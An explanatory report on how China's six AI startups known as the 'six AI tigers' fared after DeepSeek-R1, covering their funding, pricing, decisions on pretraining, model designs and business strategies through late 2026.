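# The 2025 shakeout of China's "six AI tigers"

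## Who were the six AI tigers, and why were they expected to fail?

"Six AI tigers" (大模型六小虎, roughly "six little tigers of large models") is the Chinese press's name for six startups: Zhipu, MiniMax, Baichuan, Moonshot, StepFun and 01.AI. Each trained its own large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and by the end of 2024 investors valued each at more than $1 billion. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company outside the group, released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and was free to download. Within weeks investors, journalists and one of the six founders were predicting a shakeout.

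Most of the details in the table come from two versions of a cover story in the Chinese business magazine Caixin: Liu and Han (2025), *Chinese AI Startups Make Gains in Challenge to U.S.-based OpenAI*, and Liu, *The Emergence of the Six Little Tigers*. Moonshot's valuation comes from TechNode (2025), which reported it in January.

| Company | Founder | Founded | Main product | Last valuation before January 2025 |
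|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Tang Jie and Zhang Peng, of Tsinghua University | 2019 | GLM models, ChatGLM chatbot | over 20bn yuan ($2.7bn) |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, formerly of SenseTime | 2021 | Talkie companion app, Hailuo AI | about $3bn |
| Baichuan | Wang Xiaochuan, formerly of Sogou | 2023 | Baichuan models, medical AI | 20bn yuan ($2.7bn) |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin | 2023 | Kimi chatbot | $3bn |
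| StepFun | Jiang Daxin, formerly of Microsoft | 2023 | Step models for text, speech and video | over $1bn |
| 01.AI | Kai-Fu Lee, formerly of Google China | 2023 | Yi models | over $1bn |

These were small companies. Zhipu, the largest, had nearly 1,000 employees, and StepFun had about 300.

### The war of a hundred models

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Osawa and Yang noted that the Chinese government blocks OpenAI's services. This left the home market open to anyone who could build a substitute. By September 2023, the brokerage CLSA had counted at least 130 Chinese large language models, and a senior Tencent executive spoke of a "war of a hundred models". The Japan Times (2023) reported that investors were already warning of a shakeout because costs were rising and profits were scarce.

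The phrase "hundred model war" (百模大战) had been in use for some months by then. Colville's *Hundred Model War* cites an early use on a podcast in March 2023, where an unnamed entrepreneur expected the contest to leave only a few strong models. State media adopted the phrase as a sign of national vigour. But Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, complained at a Shanghai conference in July 2024 that the war had wasted a great deal of computing power on too many models with too few uses.

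The tigers were the startups that came through this first round. Early in 2024, South China Morning Post's *China's 4 new 'AI tigers'* listed only Baichuan, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax, with valuations from about $1.3 billion to $2.5 billion. The group grew to six with 01.AI and StepFun, which was the last to come to public notice, in March 2024. Some outlets called them the "six little dragons", echoing the "four little dragons" of an earlier Chinese boom in image recognition.

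### Training a model and releasing it

Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of making such a model. The model goes through trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words), predicting each one from those before it, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. This takes a great deal of compute, which in practice means AI chips and time on them. The result is a foundation model, which is general enough to be used in many products. Frontier pretraining means doing this from scratch at a scale meant to match the best models available.

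Post-training then adapts the pretrained model to dialogue, step-by-step reasoning or a field such as medicine. A company can post-train a model that someone else pretrained, so a startup can give up pretraining and still have AI to sell.

A developer can keep its model on its own servers and charge customers by the token for access through an API, which lets their software send text to the model. Or it can release the model with open weights, so that anyone can download the weights (another word for parameters) and run the model without paying the developer.

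An industry source told Liu and Han that a company had to retrain its foundation model every three months to stay competitive, at around 300 million yuan each time. If that is roughly right, retraining cost 1.2 billion yuan ($160 million) a year, before salaries. MiniMax had annualised recurring revenue (the latest month's recurring income multiplied by twelve) of $70 million, and Zhipu's was above 10 million yuan ($1.4 million).

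The six were in some difficulty well before R1. Prices had been falling since May 2024, when DeepSeek offered an earlier model, V2, at 1 yuan per million tokens. Alibaba responded with cuts of up to 97%, according to a Reuters report carried by DW (2025). ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, priced its Doubao model 99% below the going rate and promoted the Doubao chatbot through its video apps. By September 2024, Doubao had 42 million monthly users and had overtaken Kimi.

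### What DeepSeek-R1 changed

DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund owned by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and had avoided outside investors. In December 2024 it released V3, a general model with a reported training cost of $5.58 million, about a seventh of what Liu and Han's source gave for a single retraining. R1 followed on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek (2025) attributed the improvement to large-scale reinforcement learning during post-training, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for good answers, and said this used very little data labelled by people. DeepSeek released the weights under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use without asking. It also allowed others to train their own models on R1's outputs, a practice called distillation.

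The effect on API prices was immediate. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million tokens of input and $2.19 per million of output. The price fell to $0.14 for input its servers had already stored from an earlier request, which Verdict compared with $7.50 at OpenAI. On 26 February DeepSeek introduced a 75% discount on R1 between 00:30 and 08:30 Beijing time to spread demand over the day, Bloomberg (2025) reported. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the large American cloud companies also offered R1 from their own servers, so a startup with a proprietary model of similar quality now had to compete with firms that had paid nothing to develop it. Moonshot AI's changelog for 7 April lists "Reduced model product pricing". R1 is the most likely reason, but the company didn't give one.

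Corporate and government customers moved to DeepSeek too. China National Petroleum Corporation, which had built an AI model for the energy sector, switched to DeepSeek over the Lunar New Year, according to *DeepSeek Sets Up Race for Chinese Dominance in AI* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025). One district of Shenzhen gave R1 to more than 20,000 public servants. Zhipu, Baichuan and 01.AI hoped to rely on clients like these for revenue.

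The damage among consumers is harder to measure. *2025年中国AI类App流量分析报告* (李, 2025), a traffic study for the research firm iResearch, counted 18.9 million devices using the DeepSeek app in January and 105.5 million in March. Kimi rose from 17.0 million in January to 20.7 million in February and stalled there in March, though much of the commentary implied a collapse. Of those who had favoured Kimi in February and used it relatively less in March, 73.4% were using DeepSeek. The trackers disagree about scale. QuestMobile (2025) put DeepSeek above 180 million monthly users in its second month, about twice iResearch's count of devices for February. Moonshot had also cut its advertising, which China Internet Watch's *AI apps battle for China’s mobile mindshare* blamed for Kimi's disappearance from the March download rankings.

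The six found it harder to justify further funding because they had raised money on the promise of scarce technology. Five of them had valuations above 20 billion yuan by March, Liu and colleagues reported, and now had to show that they could keep pace with DeepSeek or accept lower valuations. Han Yan, an investor in Baichuan, compared R1 to Android, the free operating system that took away much of the advantage of closed ones. Some money went to companies that ran other developers' models, such as SiliconFlow, which hosted R1 and raised more than 100 million yuan on 19 February. Still, investors had not stopped backing the six. Zhipu announced 1 billion yuan of new funding in early March, part of it from the city of Hangzhou, where DeepSeek has its headquarters.

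Staff had reasons to worry by then. Several of Baichuan's co-founders had left, and in early March the company laid off its financial services team. The Korea Times' *Open-source models and fresh funding* (2025) reported that some of 01.AI's employees had moved to Alibaba's cloud business under a partnership. It is unclear how much of this R1 caused, because ByteDance and DeepSeek were both recruiting hard, and good job offers can also unsettle staff.

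### Three predictions under one headline

Commentators in early 2025 tended to conflate three claims: that the six would stop pretraining frontier models, that they would change their line of business, and that they would close or be sold. A company can stop pretraining and change its line of business and still prosper.

The claim about pretraining had the most developed argument behind it. On 27 February Li Feifei, a vice president of Alibaba's cloud business (not the Stanford computer scientist of the same name), predicted that only a handful of companies in the world would continue large-scale pretraining. Alibaba expected to be one of them. Li reasoned that no AI company had yet found a business model that paid for itself, so pretraining would burn money until few companies were left (TMTPost, *AI Enters 'System Battle' Phase, Pretraining to Become an Oligopoly*, 2025).

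The best-known forecast came from Kai-Fu Lee, who told Bloomberg Television in March that DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance would come to dominate the Chinese market. According to The Edge Malaysia's *AI pioneer sees handful of models surviving US, China shakeout*, he reasoned that very large models took too much capital, that DeepSeek gave its models away or sold them for very little, and that venture investors had turned to applications and infrastructure. "It's just that nobody wants to fund pioneer models," he said.

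The argument works only if the startups' problem was revenue, since lower costs alone might lead more companies to train frontier models. Lee also guessed that DeepSeek ran on 2% of OpenAI's operating expenses. But a startup that matched DeepSeek for a few million dollars would still have a product that customers could get elsewhere for nothing, while DeepSeek had a hedge fund behind it and did not need the income. *DeepSeek has changed China's AI model landscape*, published by Pearls and Irritations, reports that Lee made a similar point about his own company, telling Zhou Xin that it had become hard to justify spending on proprietary models.

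Lee had a stake in the forecast. In January he had announced that 01.AI would stop pretraining trillion-parameter models, as TechNode (2025) pointed out alongside the forecast, and the company was now selling business software built on DeepSeek. If only three companies could succeed at pretraining, his decision to stop was good judgment. But he had already held similar views a year earlier, when he told Fortune (2024) that too many model companies belonged to researchers who cared only about making a great model, and that this "science fair phase" had to end.

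The safest of the three predictions was that the startups would change their business, and it too predated R1. In *China's crowded and closed generative AI market is facing a shakeout*, Che cited analysts who expected startups to turn from basic research to applications that earned money. By March 2025 some had already done so, with Baichuan concentrating on medicine and 01.AI on industry software. Zhou wrote that many startups and their investors were rethinking "even their core purposes", and compared the sector to China's electric car industry, which had nearly 500 manufacturers in 2018, fewer than ten of which many analysts expected to last.

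That comparison comes close to the third claim, since most of those car makers would disappear. Wu Shichun, the founding partner of the investment firm Plum Ventures, came closer to making that claim about the tigers. In a speech at Tsinghua University, he said he had once thought the six were paving the way for the big technology companies, but now even the big companies looked like stepping stones for DeepSeek. He called many of the sector's "unicorns" "unipigs" that raised a lot of money and struggled to earn any. Zhang (2025) combined Wu's remarks with Lee's forecast in *Only DeepSeek, Alibaba, and ByteDance Will Survive AI Competition in China*, under a headline in which the six tigers "fall". Neither man had quite said that. Wu complained about revenue and gave no date for any company's closure. Lee was talking about whose models would dominate, and he can't have meant that all six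 companies would close, because he was running one of them and had a plan for it.

### Doubts at the time

Others saw R1 as a reason to put more into research. Grace Shao, an analyst who writes the newsletter AI Proem, observed that many Chinese startups had been drifting towards consumer apps before R1 came out, and argued that strong models were still the foundation of the industry. The Korea Times described the other developers as now trying to close the gap with DeepSeek. An unnamed AI executive was less sure, telling Liu and colleagues that the company was still working out whether to push its products or improve its models first.

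DeepSeek's success suggested that the giants were not bound to win. It was a small laboratory staffed largely by recent graduates, and it had just embarrassed companies with hundreds of thousands of employees. Liang had said in July 2024 that large foundation models needed continual innovation and that there were limits to what big technology companies could manage. But the six tigers were in a different financial position from DeepSeek, because they had to satisfy investors while Liang could fund his laboratory through his hedge fund.

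Liu Zhiyuan, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, cautioned in March that the technology was changing too fast for anyone to know which path it would take. 李 made a fuller case in May, using traffic figures. If one release could multiply an app's users more than fivefold in two months, the technology had not settled, and DeepSeek could lose its users to the next breakthrough as quickly as it had gained them with R1. 李 advised AI companies to treat business applications as a source of income and never to give up research on algorithms and computing power. A startup following that advice would have to find someone to pay for the research in the meantime.

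## Why did 01.AI and Baichuan leave the race?

By the time DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 01.AI had handed the most expensive part of its research to Alibaba. Baichuan kept pretraining a little longer, then began building medical models on top of Alibaba's free ones. Both companies are still in business, and neither had run out of money when it left the race.

### 01.AI before R1

In May 2024, 01.AI released Yi-Large, a model on the scale of 100 billion parameters. Lee announced at the time that the company had begun training Yi-XLarge, which was to have about a trillion parameters, according to the Chinese news site 界面新闻 (Jiemian News). Yi-XLarge was a mixture of experts, a design that lowers the cost by using only a small part of the model for each token.

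The company may have given up on models of that size almost at once. According to ITBear's *大模型“六小虎”，现在都活得咋样？*, a November 2026 survey of the six startups, Lee later disclosed that 01.AI had decided internally in May 2024 to abandon very large models. This account is secondhand and hard to reconcile with the Yi-XLarge announcement that same month. It could still be right, because by January 2025 01.AI had faced public doubts about its commitment to pretraining for half a year. In October 2024, Lee promised publicly that the company would never give up pretraining. Few people who heard him would have taken this to mean only small models, but the promise may have been true in that narrow sense. A company can drop trillion-parameter models and still pretrain small ones, which is roughly what Jiemian found 01.AI doing in January.

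On 2 January 2025, 01.AI announced that most of its pretraining and infrastructure staff were joining Alibaba. The date comes from *李开复内部讲话* (2026), a speech Lee gave to his staff, printed by the business news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). 01.AI and Alibaba Cloud were setting up a joint laboratory for industrial models, and Lee said that people who wanted to continue training very large models had gone there. On the evening of 6 January, a rumour spread that 01.AI was selling Alibaba the whole pretraining team and its computing resources, but Lee denied it that night.

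界面新闻 largely supported him on the narrow point. Its reporters understood that some staff had simply changed employers, and cited another outlet's report that the pretraining researchers had offers from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models. A person familiar with the matter doubted that Alibaba would buy a whole team when Qwen was already strong. But whether Alibaba had bought the team or hired it made little difference to 01.AI's prospects as a model developer.

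### Lee's argument for stopping

Lee said he still believed in scaling laws, the observation that models improve predictably with more computing power and data. But he was leaving scaling to companies that could pay for it, such as Alibaba, and would cooperate with them. ITBear reported his estimate that one training run for a trillion-parameter model cost tens of millions of dollars in compute. In *对话李开复* (2026), he told 宋 that he expected only a few suppliers to last, so a startup had to ask how much it would need to raise to come first and how likely it was to succeed.

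Cost was certainly a problem for 01.AI. Its 2024 revenue was a little over 100 million yuan (about $14 million), so a single training run at Lee's price would probably have cost more than a year's revenue. In May 2024 the company expected its overseas apps to bring in more than 100 million yuan a year, but Jiemian calculated that they brought in about 30 million. Lee's price is less certain. DeepSeek reported spending far less on V3, and press reports in November 2024 put 01.AI's own training costs at $3 million. Such figures usually leave out salaries and failed experiments, but they suggest that a good model could cost less than Lee implied.

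Lee's argument depends on whether a company has to come first. He gave no figures for the capital or the odds, and the calculation changes a great deal if the fifth-best developer can still sell access to its model. Moonshot made the opposite choice and released a trillion-parameter model in July 2025. Lee's reasoning is therefore more convincing for 01.AI, which had little revenue and had been losing executives, than for startups in general.

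Lee recalled in the speech that a friend had advised him to cut the staff to ten and live off the company's cash for more than a decade. He refused and looked for customers instead.

### Selling to governments and companies

The change was hard on the staff. At the worst point a third of the desks were empty, and almost nobody clapped when Lee explained the new strategy at a company meeting. In March 2025 01.AI committed fully to business customers, and Lee became its chief salesman. He told Song that he had met more than 100 chief executives in a year and that 10% to 15% of these approaches led to a deal.

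He models the company on Palantir, the American company that sells data software to governments and large firms. In the Chinese cities of Wuhan and Neijiang, 01.AI supplies a platform for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for the user), installs it on the client's own machines and helps promote it to local companies. Abroad, it has won a national model project in Kazakhstan and formed a joint venture with the Thai conglomerate CP Group, which uses AI on chicken farms.

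01.AI took about 500 million yuan of orders in 2025 and had audited revenue of 250 million. By May 2026 it was reporting orders of more than 1.5 billion yuan. Orders are the value of signed contracts, which the company can count as revenue only as it delivers the work. A government client may take more than a year to accept a project, and payment can come even later.

Huang Xiaobin, in 虎嗅网's *曾经最像“中国OpenAI ”的公司，开始赚政府的钱* (2026), applied the 2025 ratio to the new orders and estimated 700 to 800 million yuan of revenue, much of it spread over several years. This estimate is rough because some of 2025's revenue may have come from older contracts, and some of its orders will count in later years. Huang also noted in 01.AI's favour that nearly half of the 1.5 billion yuan was in annual subscriptions, which clients may renew, unlike one-off projects.

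Profit is further away. Huang cited an industry estimate that a team of just over 200 costs 200 to 300 million yuan a year in pay, about as much as all of 2025's revenue. In the speech, Lee promised a break-even quarter "next year", meaning 2027, although 虎嗅网's summary above the text gives 2026. He said people should then stop calling 01.AI a little tiger and call it a leopard (金钱豹, literally "money leopard"). Huang suspected that by breaking even Lee meant an adjusted profit that leaves out share-based pay. That would matter because Lee announced 20 million new share options in the same speech.

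Critics have doubts about 01.AI's business. Huang counted at least six departures among co-founders and senior executives, and warned that the company's orders came from a few large clients, so trouble with any one of them would hurt it. A harsher article, 虎嗅网's *一个AI时代的旧神，换个马甲就能赚钱？* (2026), argued that clients were really buying Lee's reputation and that the company still depended on custom work it could not easily reuse. It compared 01.AI with SenseTime, a leader of the earlier image-recognition boom. SenseTime lost 4.3 billion yuan on revenue of 3.8 billion in 2024, and a year later it still had more than 3.3 billion yuan in receivables over three years old.

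Lee answers that AI has made custom work cheap. He told 宋 that turning a demonstration into a usable product now takes between a day and two months, and that 01.AI can sell the same management tools to chief executives in different industries because they have much the same problems. That is plausible, but repeat sales made without Lee present would be better evidence.

He also rejects the idea that 01.AI has abandoned large models. He told 张 in *李开复的AI新战场，为何是杭州？* (2026) that the company's platform lets clients choose among DeepSeek, Qwen and others, so no single supplier can lock them in. This addresses dependence on one supplier, but not Huang's complaint that 01.AI has lost a technical advantage, since any competitor can download the same models.

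On 28 October 2026 01.AI signed an agreement to put its headquarters in Linping, a manufacturing district of Hangzhou. Lee plans to list the company in 2027. A prospectus should show how much of the company's revenue recurs and how much comes from its largest clients.

### Baichuan's turn to medicine

Baichuan had more to give up than 01.AI. In July 2024 it raised 5 billion yuan at a valuation of 20 billion yuan before the investment. According to a former employee whose account ITBear repeated, its API business relied on financial clients, brought in more than 100 million yuan that year and was for a time ahead of Zhipu's. In March 2025 the company cut its finance team. In April its founder, Wang Xiaochuan, wrote to all staff that Baichuan had spread itself too thin, had gone into commercial work too early, and would now concentrate on medicine.

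Wang had talked about medical applications in 2024, and two weeks before R1 appeared, Jiemian was already describing Baichuan as a company that had turned to medicine. Baichuan then dropped nearly everything else. Almost all the co-founders opposed this, according to a press report that ITBear cited. At least seven senior people left, including the technical co-founder Xie Jian and the president, Ru Liyun, though some of the departures came before the April letter. The staff fell from a peak of about 450 to under 200.

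A lack of money doesn't seem to have forced the decision. Wang puts the company's cash at 3 billion yuan. That would cover two and a half years of retraining at the pace and cost Caixin's source described, not counting salaries.

### Which models did Baichuan pretrain?

Baichuan's technical reports are the best evidence of when it stopped pretraining its own models. *Baichuan-M1* (2025), published in February, describes a medical model trained from scratch on 20 trillion tokens, and contrasts this with the usual method of adding medical training to an existing model. The released version had 14 billion parameters, which was small by then, but Baichuan had still pretrained it itself.

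Seven months later, Baichuan's researchers adopted the method they had contrasted with their own and built M2 from an existing model. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) states that they started from Qwen2.5-32B-Base, an open model from Alibaba. They trained it further on medical textbooks, guidelines and anonymised patient records, and then on 2 million example answers, using DeepSeek-R1 as the main source of worked reasoning. Finally, the model practised on simulated patients and was rewarded for good consultations.

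M3's origin is harder to trace. *Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) refers to a "Baichuan-M3 base model" without explaining where it came from, and lists a Qwen3 model of the same size among the competitors tested. But Baichuan acknowledged Qwen3 as the base on the model's download page. The origin of M4, released in June 2026, is unclear because *Baichuan-M4* (2026) describes the reinforcement learning but does not name the base model. Baichuan therefore moved its main medical models onto Alibaba's models between February and September 2025. It may have continued some pretraining separately, but M2 and M3 did not depend on it.

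Baichuan's models did well on medical tests despite their borrowed base. OpenAI's HealthBench has 5,000 realistic conversations about health and 48,562 grading criteria written by 262 doctors. M2 scored 60.1 and M3 scored 65.1, against 63.3 for GPT-5.2-High, a recent OpenAI model at the time. On the 1,000 hardest conversations, M3 scored 44.4 and GPT-5.2-High scored 42.0. Baichuan called M3's result the best yet, although its M2 report had given the older GPT-5 a score of 46.2 on the same conversations. Baichuan also ran the tests itself and had trained its models with rewards based on similar lists of criteria, so the scores may overstate how well M3 would do with patients.

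Baichuan accepted a slightly lower score to make M3 more reliable. Without the training against false statements, the model scored 66.2, but evidence contradicted 4.68% of its claims, compared with 2.45% in the final version. In January 2026 Baichuan followed it with M3 Plus, which links each medical conclusion to the supporting paragraph in a research paper, according to TMTPost's *Baichuan Intelligence Launches Medical AI Model M3 Plus with “Evidence Anchoring” Technology* (2026). Baichuan offers M3 to medical institutions free of charge. M4 is for use under a doctor's supervision, and the company does not claim that regulators have approved it as a medical device.

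ITBear was sceptical of Baichuan's medical strategy as a business. The company had dropped work that was growing, and the most valuable medical data come from real consultations, not the literature. Wang thought medicine was where a startup could build something the giants couldn't easily copy. M4's design partly addresses the objection about data by feeding doctors' corrections and patients' follow-up questions back into training. It is still unknown whether hospitals will pay for the result.

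### How much of this did R1 cause?

01.AI retreated 18 days before DeepSeek released R1, so R1 can't have been the cause. DeepSeek may still have contributed through V2 and the price war of May 2024, the month Lee reportedly decided to stop. The investor Zhu Xiaohu complained that prices had fallen below cost and that startups could not match them. R1 later made the decision look wise and gave 01.AI a strong free model to sell services around.

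R1 better explains Baichuan's exit than 01.AI's. Baichuan cut its financial-industry team within weeks of R1's release and switched to Qwen within months. Banks that could run R1 themselves had less reason to pay for Baichuan's API. But Wang blamed the company's lack of focus, and his interest in medicine predated R1, as did the Qwen2.5 models that replaced Baichuan's own. The most direct contribution from R1 that Baichuan's researchers documented was the worked reasoning it supplied for M2.

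Lee was under more pressure than Wang, who had far more money and overruled most of his partners. Neither could easily have changed his mind afterwards, because 01.AI's pretraining staff were working for Alibaba and Baichuan had lost its technical co-founder and more than half its people.

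## How did the other four stay in the race?

Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun kept pretraining, but in the first half of 2025 they did not look much healthier than 01.AI and Baichuan. Most of the six went quiet after R1, and reorganisations and resignations followed, according to KrASIA's *China's “AI tigers” return to the ring*, translated from the Chinese outlet 36Kr. By early July, about 41% of their staff had marked themselves as open to new jobs on Maimai, a careers site. It is hard to tell how unusual that was without a figure for other technology companies. Zhang (2025), in *MiniMax and Moonshot Intensify AI Race as IPO Pressure Mounts*, counted four executives who had left Zhipu since January.

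Moonshot had the bad luck to release its reasoning model, Kimi K1.5, within two hours of R1, and hardly anyone noticed it. ITBear reported that the Kimi app's monthly users fell from 21.65 million to 9.03 million over 2025. iResearch's count had stayed fairly steady until March, so most of the fall probably came later, after Moonshot had cut its advertising. The company may have knowingly accepted part of the loss.

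### Giving away the best model

The recovery began in June and July 2025, when all four companies released new flagship models within about six weeks. They published the weights, used mixture-of-experts designs and sold access through APIs and subscriptions. Three of them concentrated on coding and agent work, while StepFun put more emphasis on images.

Open weights were the biggest change. Before R1, the tigers that published weights mostly did so for small and medium models, as a showcase, and kept their best models behind an API. ITBear found that by mid-2025 no startup still in the race was keeping its flagship closed.

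The companies released open models partly for publicity, even though DeepSeek had caused their trouble by giving its model away. An app developer told 36Kr that a model's first users are always developers, who can find and try an open model at once, and that a company can hardly build momentum without them.

The other reason is that a free model still needs expensive machines. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, is about 5.56 terabytes at the precision commonly used in training, and just holding it takes more than 70 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, according to 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*. Most customers would rather pay someone else to run it. They can pay a cloud company that hosts the same weights instead of Moonshot, but Moonshot gets a short head start. It launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July.

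Moonshot has also charged well above DeepSeek's price. *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) reported that in July 2026 a million tokens of output cost $15 on Moonshot's K3, $4.40 on Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $0.87 on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with $50 on Anthropic's Fable. By August 2026 API sales made up more than 70% of Moonshot's recurring revenue, despite fears in early 2025 that nobody would pay for a model when a good one was free.

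Many of the buyers are abroad. In one week of July 2026, Chinese models handled 57% of the tokens that American firms used on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between models. That figure probably overstates Chinese models' share of the whole market, since OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around. But Gordon found larger companies using them too. Coinbase halved its AI spending by moving employees to Kimi and GLM, DoorDash used Kimi for its simpler coding work, and the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi.

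### How a mixture of experts works

Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025, shows why this design suited companies with little compute. In each layer of a language model, attention combines information from different tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. The feed-forward networks usually hold most of the model's parameters, and an ordinary "dense" model uses all of them for every token.

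In 60 of K2's 61 layers, Moonshot replaced the single feed-forward network with 384 smaller ones, called experts. Each of these layers has its own experts and a small router, which scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. A shared expert also processes every token. The layer then adds up the results, giving more weight to the experts that scored higher, and passes the sum to the next layer. The experts specialize during training, without anyone assigning them subjects.

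As a result, K2 uses about 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters, or 3%, for any one token. Each token takes roughly as much computation as in a dense model with 32 billion parameters, both in training and in use, while the full trillion give K2 far more room to store what it has learned. K2 still needs enough memory for all its parameters, because the router may select any expert and the machines have to keep all of them loaded.

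StepFun's engineers warned against judging cost by parameter counts alone. In *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), they calculated that Alibaba's Qwen3-235B was only 10% cheaper to run than DeepSeek-V3, though it had 65% fewer total parameters and 40% fewer active ones. They attributed much of this to the attention step, and argued that a model with too few active experts can leave chips underused. They were making the case for their own design, but the point also applies to K2, which has a smaller active share than any other model in the table below.

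| Model | Company | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (for comparison) | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 671bn | 37bn | 5.5% |
| MiniMax-M1 | MiniMax | June 2025 | 456bn | 45.9bn | 10% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 1,043bn | 32bn | 3% |
| Step-3 | StepFun | July 2025 | 321bn | 38bn | 12% |
| GLM-4.5 | Zhipu | July 2025 | 355bn | 32bn | 9% |

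StepFun began developing a mixture-of-experts model in late 2023, before DeepSeek's success. Zhipu's first model with this design was GLM-4.5.

### The models of summer 2025

The scores in this part come from the companies' own tests and reflect the competition in mid-2025. Every closed model named here has since been overtaken.

MiniMax-M1 came first. MiniMax built it by training its pretrained model, MiniMax-Text-01, on another 7.5 trillion tokens, 70% of them from science, code, books and reasoning. It then used reinforcement learning for three weeks on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, which would have cost $534,700 to rent. That figure excludes the cost of earlier training.

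M1's main advantage was in long texts. The computation needed for ordinary attention grows with the square of the text's length, so MiniMax used a more efficient kind in seven of every eight layers. M1 needed about a quarter of the computation that R1 did to write 100,000 tokens. MiniMax reported in *MiniMax-M1* (2025) that M1 beat the original R1 overall, and beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on TAU-Bench, a test of using software tools to help customers. DeepSeek's updated R1 from May was still better at competition mathematics and programming.

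Moonshot had been working on K2 since late 2024, so R1 cannot have prompted the project, although it may have influenced the decision to publish the weights. Moonshot pretrained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the model scored 65.8% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in open-source software. K2 did this without the long written reasoning that R1 produces before answering.

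K2 caught Zhipu by surprise. An industry insider told 36Kr that Moonshot had kept the details secret until release day, and Zhipu then hurried through the last month of training GLM-4.5 to catch up on coding and agent work. Zhipu had pretrained the model on more text than Moonshot used for K2, and training used 23 trillion tokens in total. GLM-4.5 scored 64.2% on SWE-bench Verified, close to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. On BrowseComp, which tests web searches for hard-to-find facts, it scored 26.4%, against 18.8% for Claude Opus 4 and 28.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini-high. Zhipu's paper *GLM-4.5* (2025) ranks the model third overall across 12 benchmarks.

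StepFun competed on the cost of running Step-3, which reads images as well as text. Its engineers put attention and the feed-forward networks on separate groups of chips, so each group could do the work it handled best. On the same type of Nvidia chip, Step-3 produced up to 4,039 tokens a second per chip, compared with 2,324 for DeepSeek-V3. One copy of Step-3 needed only 32 chips, while DeepSeek's setup used 320.

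Developers adopted the new models quickly. By 28 July K2 was the sixth most used model on OpenRouter, and GLM-4.5 ranked twentieth on its first day there. KrASIA judged that four of the six tigers were competing again, but also reported a growing view in the industry that China did not need so many foundation models.

### Four ways of selling them

Moonshot narrowed its business the most. It cut products and advertising and assigned its whole staff to K2, ITBear reported. Programmers and software companies became its main market. Losing more than half of Kimi's users then mattered less, because Moonshot was no longer competing with ByteDance and DeepSeek for consumers. The strategy was risky because a disappointing K2 would have left the company with little besides a shrinking app.

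Zhipu moved in almost the opposite direction to 01.AI. Its older business was installing customised models for government bodies, banks and energy companies, which brought steady income but meant new work for each client. From the second half of 2025 it concentrated on selling the same models to everyone through its API and a subscription for programmers, the GLM Coding Plan, which gained more than 150,000 paying users in two months. The API and its online platform brought in 15% of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 86.5% a year later. Zhipu, which now uses the name Z.ai abroad, still seeks government customers. Gordon found it courting those that want a model they can run on hardware in their own country, without depending on American suppliers.

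MiniMax already had an audience overseas, where users were more willing to pay for AI. Its companion apps, Talkie and the Chinese version Xingye, and its video generator, Hailuo AI, have together reached 300 million users, and more than 60% of MiniMax's revenue comes from abroad. In the same week as M1, it released a new video model whose clips of diving cats spread widely online. A Hailuo subscription could cost nearly $1,500 a year. MiniMax could also sell businesses access to M1 through a commercial API. By July 2026, one of its models was among the ten most used on OpenRouter, and ITBear now says the company sells both subscriptions and API access.

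StepFun stayed out of the contest for consumer apps and put its models into other companies' products. Six in ten of China's leading phone brands use its on-device models, which run on more than 42 million phones. It has also supplied the carmaker Geely with voice software for its cars. The link between this business and frontier pretraining is less clear than for the other three companies, because a phone cannot hold a model nearly as large as Step-3. StepFun may gain from using large models to train small ones, and from the reputation the large models bring, but phone makers could also buy small models from a company that never trained a large one.

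### Where the models stand in late 2026

All four were still releasing large models in 2026. Zhipu published GLM-5 in February. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that the model beat Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, when the models could use tools. GLM-5.2 followed in June. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), an October lecture with a timeline of important open models, lists GLM-5.3 from August as Zhipu's most recent.

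A November comparison in *K2-Horizon* (2026), which despite its name is not about a Moonshot model, gives some idea of how Zhipu and MiniMax differ. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was the best of the open models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, and was far ahead of them on CritPt, which tests research-level science. MiniMax-M3 avoided made-up answers better than any other model compared, including three closed ones. It is also cheap to run, with at most about 23 billion active parameters, half as many as M1.

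StepFun released Step 5 Preview in September. The model tied with Kimi K3 for second place among open models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several tests. It fell to third in October.

Of the four, Moonshot has scaled up its models the most. Its K3 model has 2.8 trillion parameters, with about 104 billion active, and sends each token to 16 of 896 experts. *Kimi K3正式开源* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reported Moonshot's claim that changes to the attention step and other parts of the design had made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among those who had expected it to take at least another six months for a Chinese model to come so close to the best American ones.

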